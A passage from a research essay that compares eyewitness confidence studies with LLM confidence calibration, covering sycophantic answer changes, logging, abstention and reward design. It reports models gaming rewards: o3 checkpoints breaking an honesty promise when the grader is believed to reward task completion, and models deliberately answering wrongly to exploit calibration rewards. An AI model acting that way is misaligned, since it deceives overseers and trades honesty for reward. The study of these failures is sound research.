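This bias also explains why Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure what agreement does in an ordinary conversation, where the model's answer is always visible. When the answer was visible, Gemma's confidence was mostly above 90% before advice had any effect. At 95% confidence, agreement from an adviser with 70% accuracy should add just under 3 points. A reaction 2.6 times too strong would add 7 points, but confidence can rise by only 5. In the study's regression, agreeing advice changed confidence by 0.17 when the answer was hidden and by only 0.01 when it was visible. The 0.01 could mean that the model ignored the agreement or that its confidence was already too close to 100% to rise much.

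### A user who says "Yes, that's correct"

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) comes closest to repeating the lineup experiment on a model. After the model gave a short factual answer, the user wrote "Yes, that's correct. Please answer again, briefly, in one short phrase." The user did this after both right and wrong answers, so the agreement carried no information about whether the answer was right. For comparison, the user instead asked the model to answer again and not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. In other conversations, the user disputed the answer and supplied a wrong one.

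Tran measured confidence using the model's stated confidence, token probability and P(True). As a fourth measure, he trained a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its first answer was right, then applied it to the second answer. The table shows the average change in each measure, as a fraction of its scale's full range, for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 trivia questions.

| User's message | Stated confidence | Token probability | P(True) | Internal classifier |
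|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Says the answer is correct | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Disputes it and supplies a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Token probability rose 14 points when the user agreed with the answer, but it rose just as much when the user neutrally asked again. Repeating an answer evidently makes its words more probable, and the user's agreement added nothing measurable. Without the neutral request for comparison, the rise would have looked like a clear effect of approval. Greenspan and Loftus's control group showed that the same mistake is possible with witnesses.

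The comparison depends somewhat on the wording of the neutral message. When the user wrote only "Again, briefly", stated confidence fell by 1 point instead of 10. Compared with that request, agreement lowered stated confidence. Tran attributes the fall mostly to the number of turns, but the short request added the same number, so something about the longer messages must matter too. A more emphatic version, in which the user repeated the answer and called it correct, lowered stated confidence by 6 points. None of the versions raised it, although this model's stated confidence averaged only about 28% and had plenty of room to rise.

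Other models responded differently to agreement. Stated confidence rose by about 1 point in Qwen2.5 3B and 4 points in Qwen2.5 14B. In Phi-4, it rose after all four main messages, including those that contradicted the model, so the rise can't be specific to approval.

I think these results are good evidence only against a large effect in small models. Nearly all the comparisons were exploratory, and the models that received the agreement had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The message is also slightly odd, because a user who says that an answer is correct and then asks for it again may not seem fully satisfied. The officer's "good, you identified the suspect" doesn't give that impression.

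### Disagreement has a much stronger effect

Most research on confidence over several turns concerns users who argue with the model. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade models to change their answers and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probability at each turn. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.26 on one set of trivia questions and by 0.10 to 0.14 on two other sets of questions, as the model became more overconfident. Across the three sets, in 24% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

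This may be compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that opposition lowers confidence, because they tracked the model's confidence in its first answer, while Zhang and colleagues measured its confidence in whatever answer it currently gave. A model that changes its answer too easily when opposed will lose confidence in the old answer and may then state the new one very confidently.

Persuasion degrades some measures of a model's confidence more than others. In Tran's test of Qwen2.5 7B, token probability became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones after a user argued for a wrong answer, with its AUROC falling from 0.85 to 0.63. The AUROC of P(True), which comes from asking the model to judge its own answer, stayed at about 0.85. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity, and its ECE stayed below 0.10 at every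 turn.

Stated confidence is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues and Tran both tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions from the same trivia dataset. After persuasion, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.44 to 0.58 in Zhang and colleagues' study but fell from 0.50 to 0.38 in Tran's. The model in Tran's study understated its accuracy by about 30 points at both turns, so the lower ECE isn't a real improvement. The results could differ because the two studies asked for confidence differently or argued with the model differently.

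A user can change a model's answers without giving an argument. When Tran's user wrote only that the answer seemed wrong, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. After "Yes, that's correct", it changed 10 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a small model trained to predict chemical reactions. The model gave up 22% to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong, compared with 3% to 6% after a neutral request to review them. It corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers.

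Truthful feedback doesn't necessarily make a model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, models read some words and made up others, then judged which words were their own and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In half the runs, they received an accurate verdict after each judgment. This lowered their confidence whether or not they were right. Without feedback, their confidence was 0.06 points higher for right judgments than for wrong ones, and with feedback it was 0.06 points lower. Both differences are tiny, but the models plainly didn't learn from the verdicts when to be confident. The runs mixed "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, so they can't show how a series of approvals would affect confidence.

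Agreeing with a model also differs from giving it useful facts. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models a growing set of hints, which should make confidence rise steadily as the answer becomes clearer. Common measures of confidence often did not rise steadily, and they were poorly calibrated as the hints accumulated. A model's confidence can therefore be unreliable over several turns even when nobody is trying to influence it.

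Kumaran and colleagues propose that models have two separate tendencies, one to stay consistent with an earlier choice and one to overreact to contradiction. They suggest that preference training may have made models too deferential, which would explain their strong reaction to criticism. But deference alone should also make models overreact to agreement, which Gemma barely did, and it would not explain why models defend their own answers when they can see them.

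### The five marks, one by one

The witness experiments suggested five marks of the feedback effect, and only two of them have had anything like a test in models.

A rise in confidence without new evidence is best established in witnesses. It also occurs readily in models, but approval doesn't seem to be the cause. Gemma's confidence rose when it was just shown its own answer, and Qwen's token probability rose when the user just asked again. Agreement had a small additional effect in one study and none in the other. Neither result rules out a larger effect in an ordinary conversation with a leading model.

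Approval should also raise confidence more for errors than for right answers. Tran's results allow a partial check, because he reported his internal classifier's scores separately for wrong answers that the model kept. A higher score means that an answer was classed as more likely to be right. On questions outside the classifier's training data, the score for these errors rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B both after agreement and after a plain request to answer again. In Llama 3 8B, it rose less after agreement (0.12) than after the request (0.20). In Qwen2.5 14B, it rose by 0.12 after agreement and fell by 0.10 after the request, as the witness effect would predict. One model out of three is weak support, particularly as Tran's other models showed no consistent rise. He published no AUROC for the answers that followed agreement, so it isn't known whether approval made confidence less informative.

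The most distinctive effect of feedback on eyewitnesses is that it changes their memory of how confident they were earlier. A brief search found no experiment that asks a model how confident it had been before a user agreed with it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) comes close. It shows a model a question with the model's earlier answer and asks for a confidence rating from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but the model gives a new rating rather than reporting how confident it was when it answered.

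Models might be expected to differ from witnesses here, since a model can read any earlier rating that is still in the conversation. Even without a rating, a user's later remark can't change what the model computed when it answered, because in the usual design the internal activity at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. A model may therefore have the record of its certainty that Wells and Bradfield think witnesses lack, and still not use it when asked. In the word experiment, after a delay and without feedback, models correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, although they had access to the whole exchange.

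Witnesses often don't notice that feedback has influenced them, and nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of models that receive approval. Prasad and Nguyen found that debating models' private notes sometimes didn't match the confidence they reported. This is a reason to distrust a model's explanation of its confidence, but the notes were about the debate, not about the influence of feedback.

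The studies of agreement measured only confidence and answers. They also did not test whether agreement changes a model's related reports, such as how easy the question was or how strong the evidence seemed.

### An experiment that would test the missing marks

A suitable experiment could combine Tran's uninformative agreement with Kumaran and colleagues' method of measuring confidence without leaving a trace:

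1. A model answers several hundred questions of which it gets about 40% wrong. The researchers record its token probabilities. They also ask for its stated confidence in a separate copy of each conversation, so that no rating appears in the one that continues.
2. The user replies "Yes, that's right", "No, that's wrong" or "Thanks, noted", at random and regardless of the answer.
3. The researchers make several copies of the conversation at this point. In one they ask how confident the model is now, and in another how confident it was when it answered. Further copies ask how hard the question was, how strong the evidence was and whether the user's reply affected the model's rating.

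The copies matter because one question can influence the answer to the next. Psychologists need separate groups of people to avoid this, but researchers can ask a model every question from the same starting point. They should also choose questions on which the model's initial confidence is moderate, since confidence that starts at 98% can't rise much.

The question about earlier confidence would give the clearest result, because a user's agreement shouldn't change how confident the model says it was before. If that reported confidence rose more after "Yes, that's right" than after "Thanks, noted", and rose most for wrong answers, the model would show the same distortion as Wells and Bradfield's witnesses.

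Researchers could help explain such a result by leaving the original rating visible in some conversations, to see whether a written record protects the model's report. They could also repeat the experiment on the Tülu 3 versions from before and after DPO, to see whether preference training makes a model more susceptible to a user's approval. None of the studies of agreement has tested this.

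## Lineup safeguards applied to questioning a model

A user's agreement seems to add little to a model's confidence, at least in small models, but giving the model an argument or showing it its own earlier answer can change its confidence a great deal. Lineup reformers have spent decades working out how to question witnesses without influencing them. Some of their safeguards can be used with models almost unchanged, while others depend on how human memory works.

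### Lineup reform since 1998

Four of the five rules for a pristine lineup, all but the limit of one suspect, were recommendations in a 1998 review for the American Psychology-Law Society. In 2020 the society issued nine recommendations, with Gary Wells as lead author. According to Amendola and colleagues, they keep the four from 1998 and add five:

- Police should interview the witness before the lineup and document what the witness reports.
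- They should have evidence against a person before putting that person in a lineup.
- They should film the whole procedure, including the instructions and the confidence statement.
- They should not test the same witness on the same suspect twice.
- They should hold a lineup instead of a showup whenever they can.

The interview should take place as soon as possible after the crime, according to Forensic Magazine's *Improving Eyewitness Identification Key to Protecting Innocent People*. Filming matters because lawyers may ask about the identification long afterwards, when the witness has forgotten some of what the officer said. *Are eyewitnesses certain that what they remember is true?* (Ghelman, 2026) describes new research by the psychologist Stephen Charman on how accurately witnesses remember their instructions and any feedback.

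Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021) broadened the advice against repeated tests in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*. They argue that courts should rely on the first test and disregard later ones, including when a witness identifies the defendant in court. Brandon Garrett, one of the four authors, had previously disputed part of Wixted and Wells's case for trusting confidence.

The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* explains that a witness judges a face in a lineup by comparing it with a memory of the culprit, and that this comparison leaves a new memory of the face. The face will seem familiar at the next test, even if the witness rejected it at the first. The witness may easily assume that the familiarity comes from the crime.

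Charles Don Flores's case shows how much can depend on this. In 1998 a neighbour saw two men enter a house near Dallas shortly before the woman who lived there was found shot dead. The neighbour described one of them as a white man with shoulder-length hair. Police showed her a lineup containing Flores, a Hispanic man with a crew cut, and she didn't pick anyone. At his trial the next year she confidently identified him. In 2021 he was still on death row.

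Police have adopted some safeguards much more widely than others. These figures for photo lineups come from the survey by Amendola and colleagues:

| Practice | Share of agencies |
|---|---|
| Has a written policy | 92% |
| Warns witnesses that the culprit may be absent | 86% |
| Prohibits feedback after the identification | 63% |
| Requires a video recording | 48% |
| Asks whether the witness has already seen a photo of the suspect | 43% |
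| Reports that neither the detective, the administrator nor the prosecutor knew which photo showed the suspect | 13% |

Most of these questions went to about 85 agencies and concerned 2019, so the table shows police practice just before the 2020 recommendations. Written policies had spread quickly since the previous national survey, published in 2013, in which only 36% of agencies had one for photo lineups. The share of agencies using the warning had risen only slightly from 84%.

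State rules vary too. By 2018, police in half the states had the new policies in place, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US states change up suspect lineup policies to improve accuracy*. Indiana's first such law, passed in 2025, requires the warning, suitable fillers and a record of the witness's confidence, but not blind administration, according to Sanford's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* (2025). If police found the suspect through facial recognition software, they must also have other evidence before holding a lineup.

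### Logging the first answer

An immediate confidence statement protects a court from relying on confidence that grew later. Similarly, a developer can log a model's first answer and its confidence in that answer before the user replies. As in the experiment proposed above, the developer can record token probabilities and ask for stated confidence in a separate copy of the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse a later confidence reading can be. Their simulated users tried to talk three models out of their answers on three sets of questions. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE).

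| Model | Token probability, first answer | Token probability, after the argument | Stated confidence, first answer | Stated confidence, after the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The first reading was better calibrated in 17 of the 18 comparisons behind these averages. The users in them argued against the answer, so the comparisons don't show what happens when users agree. But logging the first reading protects it from any later influence and takes almost no effort.

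However, recording a model's first stated confidence doesn't make it accurate. Witnesses at a fair lineup are well calibrated on average, but these models' stated confidence was already off by 26 to 33 points before anyone argued with them.

The log should also record the conditions of the questioning, as a film does for a lineup. A saved conversation shows what the user wrote, but it may leave out the developer's hidden instructions, the exact model version and the sampling temperature. Any of these could change the model's confidence, and nobody can repeat the test without them.

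### A worked example of a log

Suppose a developer gives a model 400 questions with known answers and records its initial confidence in each answer. A script replies "Yes, that's right" to 200 answers chosen at random and "Thanks, noted" to the other 200. The developer then remeasures the model's confidence in the same answers. For simplicity, assume that each half starts with 60 answers at 90% confidence or more, 57 of them right.

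| When the developer measures confidence | Answers at 90% or more | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reply (each half) | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| After "Thanks, noted" | 72 | 66 | 92% |
| After "Yes, that's right" | 120 | 97 | 81% |

Agreement doubles the number of highly confident answers, and their accuracy falls from 95% to 81%. Only 40 of the 60 newly confident answers are right, so the number of errors rises from 3 to 23. Confidence also rises after the neutral reply, so agreement accounts for only 11 of the 14 percentage points lost.

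These figures are invented, and the effect is much larger than any Tran found. Even so, the 11-point difference is only a little over two standard errors, so it could easily go undetected in a log half this size. In a log of ordinary conversations, users also wouldn't agree at random. If they agree more often with right answers, highly confident answers could look accurate after agreement even though the agreement had inflated the model's confidence.

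However large the effect turns out to be, the developer can use the log to go back to the first reading and find the 60 answers that are 95% reliable.

### The base model as an earlier record

Training may have inflated a model's confidence before anyone asks it a question, and then even its first answer comes too late to measure its original confidence. Police can't question a witness as they were before an officer's remark, but developers can do something close to this by questioning the base model, if they have kept it.

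In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the base model to choose a temperature for the trained one. An earlier method did this by giving both models the same multiple-choice questions and matching the trained model's confidence to the base model's wherever they chose the same answer. It ignored the questions on which they disagreed, because the trained model may have learned the right answer during its further training, and matching the base model's low confidence there would make it underconfident.

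Luo and colleagues found a way to use those questions too. A language model computes its answer in a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional answer from each one. When the two models disagree in the end, their provisional answers usually part sharply at one layer. The method compares how each model settles on its answer from that layer onwards. For each question, it calculates

$$L(\tau) = (1-w)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{trained},\tau}\bigr) + w\,\bigl(S_{\text{trained}}(\tau)-S_{\text{base}}\bigr)^2$$

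Here τ is the temperature, and the first term is the KL divergence between the two models' final probabilities. *S* measures how evenly a model's support for its answer is spread over the later layers. Trained models with extreme confidence had unusually low values of *S*. The weight *w* is larger when the models disagree more strongly. The method picks the temperature that minimizes the average *L*, without using the correct answers.

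| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, matched where the models agree | ECE, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |

A temperature fitted with the right answers did only slightly better, at 0.015 for the Llama model and 0.023 for the Qwen model. A temperature fitted on one kind of question often fails on another, but because this method needs no answer key, a developer could refit the temperature for a new subject with only a list of questions.

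The correction is still a single temperature, so it can repair a stretched scale like System C's but can't separate answers that all have the same confidence, as in System B. It also relies on the base model being well calibrated on the questions being asked. Outsiders can use it only when a developer releases both models, so for most commercial assistants, only the company could apply it.

### Fillers as plausible wrong answers

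Fillers in a lineup expose witnesses who are guessing. A model's answer normally stands alone, like the suspect in a showup. To add fillers, the questioner can also ask how confident the model is in several plausible wrong answers.

Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer to each of two questions. On the first question, it gives three rival answers 10%, 5% and 5%. On the second, it gives them 80%, 70% and 60%. Only one answer to each question can be right, so the ratings for each question should add up to no more than 100%. Dividing each 90% by the total for its question gives 82% for the first answer (90/110) and 30% for the second (90/300). Temperature scaling could not separate these two answers, because both started at 90%.

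Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that totals like the second one are common with multiple-choice questions. Their finding doesn't show that dividing by the total would make the models' confidence more accurate.

Models can write the fillers. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B write wrong options for 2,000 difficult factual questions. For a question about who received a particular engineering award in 2010, all four options were Japanese names. The model they tested chose the right answer 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wrong options must have been tempting.

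In a 2021 study by Colloff and others, witnesses did best when the fillers in a lineup matched the culprit's description but otherwise looked unlike the suspect. By analogy, a good filler for a model would fit the question but clearly differ from the proposed answer. If the options included both "Paris" and "Paris, France", the model would split its confidence between two versions of the same answer. A questioner can also adapt the standard test of lineup fairness by showing another model the four options without the question. If the options are fair, that model should pick the right one about a quarter of the time.

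Poor fillers may be worse than none. In a 2017 experiment by Key and colleagues, the fastest and most confident witnesses were as accurate with showups, which have no fillers, as with fair lineups, but less accurate with biased lineups. Similarly, a model that compares its answer with three absurd alternatives will look certain whether or not its answer is right.

Police know that every filler is innocent, but if nobody knows the answer to a question, one of the model's "wrong" options may be right, however well the fillers are chosen. High confidence in a rival answer then shows that the model doesn't clearly favor one answer, but not which answer is wrong. Fillers are therefore worth trying where a model gives nearly everything the same high rating, though they first need testing on questions with known answers.

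### Permission not to answer

The warning that the culprit may be absent is meant to stop witnesses from choosing somebody just because they feel they should. The matching instruction for a model is that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

Amendola and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Clark and others in which the warning made witnesses less willing to choose but no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. The warning is still good policy if convicting an innocent person is worse than missing a guilty one. Permission to abstain should likewise change how much confidence a model needs before it answers, without giving it any more information.

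Each of the three imaginary systems from the start got 75 of 100 questions right. Suppose the user tells them to answer only when they are more than 75% confident, with one point for a right answer and a loss of three for a wrong one.

| | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (calibrated) | 50 | 45 | 5 | 30 |
| System B (95% on everything) | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
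| System C (stretched scale) | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

System A withholds the answers it gave at 60% confidence. Systems B and C never report confidence below 85%, so the instruction has no effect on them. Correcting C's confidence scale first would let it match A, but correcting B's would make it stop answering, because all its answers would be at 75%.

A vague instruction may also fail, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays. A stated confidence threshold is better because anyone can check whether the model kept to it, but it is only as reliable as the model's confidence. Developers should therefore correct a model's confidence before relying on its abstentions.

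Questioners should also log the model's confidence in each "I don't know". Police are less careful to do the equivalent with witnesses. In the survey by Amendola and colleagues, 99% of agencies required officers to document confidence when a witness identified someone, but only 86% required it when the witness didn't.

### Asking again

A lineup changes the witness's memory, but asking a model a question doesn't change its parameters, so a new conversation can start from the same state as the first. The questioner only has to make sure the assistant isn't carrying over notes from earlier conversations.

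The rule against repeated tests still makes sense within one conversation, because a model that can see its first answer is much less likely to change it. Witnesses similarly tend to pick the same person again if that person appears in a later lineup. Repeating a question in the same conversation therefore partly measures how firmly the model sticks to its first answer.

Asking the question again from scratch is more informative, because disagreement among the answers can reveal uncertainty that a single answer would not show, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the same parameters produce every answer, and many of the near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues studied were repeated unchanged each time.

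Asking a question repeatedly also lets the questioner choose a convenient result. If a model words a wrong answer confidently 20% of the time, someone who asks five times will get at least one confident version 67% of the time. Keeping only that version would be like showing a witness lineups until they sounded sure. The questioner should decide beforehand how many times to ask, and log every answer.

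### Presenting the answer as the user's

A questioner can ask a model to judge its own answer as though somebody else had given it. To do this, the questioner starts a new conversation, puts the question and the model's answer together in the user's message, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. Lineups can't offer this safeguard, because an officer can't ask witnesses to judge their own identifications this way.

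Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed this after finding that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. The table gives the average ECE for the six open models they tested on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Base model | Assistant, answer shown as its own | Assistant, answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
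| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Moving the answer closed about half the gap between assistant and base model for P(True) and about five-sixths of it for percentages. On the verbal scale, the assistants became better calibrated than the base models. The gain ranged from almost nothing for Qwen3 4B's P(True) to 0.44 for Qwen3 30B's verbal ratings. For GPT-5.2 it was between 0.08 and 0.11. On questions without listed options, which are closer to ordinary use, the six open models gained 0.06 for P(True), 0.15 for percentages and 0.18 for verbal ratings.

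Part of the multiple-choice gain may come simply from lower confidence overall. The researchers asked about all four options, three of which were wrong, so lowering confidence in every option tends to improve the ECE. They also reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that assigned 25% to every option would score 0.188 without distinguishing any answer from another. When the answer was shown as the user's, the assistants averaged 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for verbal ratings, so only the verbal ratings scored slightly better than that uninformative model.

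Some results were better than the averages suggest. Both Qwen3 models scored about 0.06 on the verbal scale, which they could not have done without telling right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Across all the models, the change was clearest for some of the wrong answers. Models gave these answers almost no confidence when the answers appeared to come from the user, but up to 60% when they appeared to be the model's own.

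The method takes little effort and needs no access to a model's parameters, so ordinary users can try it. They should keep the message neutral, since "I'm sure it's B" would add the kind of pressure the method is supposed to avoid. Developers should check whether the method improves the AUROC as well as the ECE before relying on it to find errors.

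## Lineup safeguards applied to training a model

Careful questioning comes too late if training has already rewarded a model for sounding sure. Developers can try to prevent this during training because they decide what earns reward. In a lineup, a blind administrator doesn't know who the suspect is and so can't reward the witness for choosing that person. The counterpart in training is a scorer that can't see how confident an answer is.

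### Hiding confidence from the scorer

Leng and colleagues built a scorer of this kind to counter reward models' preference for high ratings. Some of their training prompts ask the model to end its answer with a confidence rating, which they convert to a number *s* between 0 and 1. They delete the rating before the reward model scores the answer. They then compare the score, r̂, with Δ, a running average of recent scores in which each new batch counts for 10%. The final reward is

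$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

with *w* set to 2. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 earns 4.6 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.8 if it stated 20%. For an answer that scores −1, the same statements earn −2.6 and 0.2. High confidence therefore pays only when the answer scores above average.

Their second method leaves the rating visible and retrains the reward model instead. They attach random high and low ratings to the chosen answer *y*<sub>c</sub> and the rejected answer *y*<sub>r</sub> in each preference pair, then minimise

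$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,\text{high})-R(y_c,\text{low})\bigr)-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,\text{low})-R(y_r,\text{high})\bigr)$$

The first term trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on the better answer, and the second trains it to do the reverse on the worse answer. Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct.

These are the averages for Llama3-8B over six sets of questions, answered without step-by-step reasoning:

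| Preference training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts ask for ratings | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Some prompts ask for ratings, original reward model | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Same prompts, ratings hidden from the reward model | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Same prompts, retrained reward model | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Accuracy was about 54% in all four runs, and scores on two tests of chat ability changed little. Both methods undid most of the harm the original reward model had caused but added almost no discrimination beyond that, and an AUROC of 0.56 is still close to chance.

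The formula for blind scoring helps explain the modest results. With *w* at 2, it simplifies to

$$r = \Delta + 2s\,(\hat r - \Delta)$$

so the stated confidence works like the size of a bet on beating the average. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above the average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. The expected gain is 0.4 × *s*, which is highest when the model states complete confidence. The rule rewards betting everything or nothing, and never rewards an honest 60%.

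### Why a blind scorer is not enough

A reward model has to grade every answer, whereas a blind lineup administrator doesn't have to judge whether the witness is right. Hiding the confidence rating from the reward model doesn't make its grades more accurate. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the best of five reward models scored a plain right answer above a plain wrong one only 76% of the time. When a wrong answer scores well, blind scoring rewards the model being trained for being confident in it.

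The method also hides only the rating, so a reward model can still give a lower score to an answer that contains "I'm not entirely sure" in its body. Because the running average covers every kind of prompt, nearly all answers on a topic that the reward model scores generously may count as above average, whether or not they are right.

The blind-scored Llama model remained very overconfident on school mathematics when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. It got about 10% of the problems right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.80, so it must have stated about 90% confidence on average.

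Retraining has a related weakness, because it treats the answer raters preferred as the one that deserves confidence. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by intervening in the reward models' internal activity. This doubled the correlation between confidence and correctness for one model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, and made it the best they tested. A better reward model helps, but it still needs some information about the answer.

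### Models that work out what the grader wants

Blind administration also protects against witnesses who look to the officer for clues. Models can similarly learn to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that does what its developers intend.

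Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained one on thousands of invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

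| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The researchers put the beliefs into documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They limit their claims to the tasks they tried, mostly about code, and did not measure confidence.

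Still, the result shows a limit of the lineup comparison. A witness normally sees one lineup and can't learn much from an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect. A model in training receives thousands of rewards and can learn from them what the scorer favours, even if the scorer is blind. A model trained to state modest confidence might therefore do so only when there are signs that its answers will be graded. Developers could check this by adapting the same method to tell one copy of the model that graders reward high confidence and another that they reward accurate confidence, then comparing the copies' confidence on the same questions.

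### Letting raters say "cannot judge"

Raters in preference training usually have to choose, even when they have no basis for a choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite sixty years of research showing that people readily give opinions they don't hold. In surveys, adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change the pattern of answers. They found similar problems in ratings of chatbots. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When a rater in that dataset scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases.

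Giving raters a "cannot judge" option would work like warning witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup. Suppose raters see 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is right and the other wrong, and one sounds confident while the other hedges. The confident answer is right in half of the pairs. Raters can check 400 of the pairs, and they always choose the right answer in those. In the other 600 they can judge only by tone, and they choose the confident answer 70% of the time.

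| What raters do with the 600 pairs they can't check | Share of comparisons won by the confident answer |
|---|---|
| Choose in all of them | 62% |
| Decline 500, which the developer discards | 54% |
| Decline 500, which the developer counts as ties | 52% |

These differences matter because training amplifies small preferences. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the earlier formula multiplies the odds of a confident answer by about 130 when raters favour it 62% of the time, but by only 2.2 when they favour it 52% of the time. Counting declined pairs as ties works better than discarding them because a tie trains the reward model to give tone no weight.

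The option to decline helps only if raters notice when they can't judge. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed more errors in assertive answers, so raters might decline least often on those answers, where declining matters most. Others might decline everything to save effort. Developers could catch both problems by mixing in pairs whose right answer is known, much as police use fillers in lineups. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test such an option, and they leave open whether filtering out unreliable ratings produces better reward models.

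### Paying for accurate confidence

Developers can reward a model for stating confidence that matches how often it is right, because they have thousands of questions with known answers. Police can't reward a witness in the same way, because a witness usually makes only one identification and police rarely learn for certain who was guilty.

The squared penalty described earlier makes honesty the best policy for any given answer, but it creates a loophole. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence never pays a penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* closes the loophole by adding a point for being right:

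$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The second term disappears only when *c* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. What remains is *p*², which grows with *p*, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance:

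| Answer and stated confidence | Squared penalty alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, 100% | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| A, 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| A, 30% | −0.33 | 0.27 |
| B, 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the penalty alone, the deliberately wrong answer does best. Under the combined reward, answer A with an honest 60% does.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that the combined reward is safe only if the penalty's weight is no more than 1. At a weight of 2, a model that honestly reports 40% confidence has an expected reward of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, so it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. The paper reports that models exploited badly designed rewards in this way on real datasets. A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, can fail too. When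 it is combined with one point for correctness, a model that honestly reports 20% confidence has an expected reward of −0.30.

The same paper connects these rewards to the tests that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which a model should answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold. Suppose a threshold *t* is drawn at random, with low values more likely than high ones. If the model's stated confidence is above *t*, a right answer earns 1 and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Otherwise, the answer earns nothing. With the right distribution of thresholds, the average score equals the combined reward. Developers can also choose rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which tended to make models more cautious in the paper's experiments.

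Small changes to the formula can remove the incentive to report confidence honestly. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the plain difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring it. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty would then be 0.40 for complete confidence and 0.48 for an honest 60%. The paper is right that open-ended answers often have no answer key, which is a more basic obstacle. It suggests using agreement among repeated answers instead, but many of the near-certain errors described earlier were repeated unchanged every time, so this could reward a model for being sure of them.

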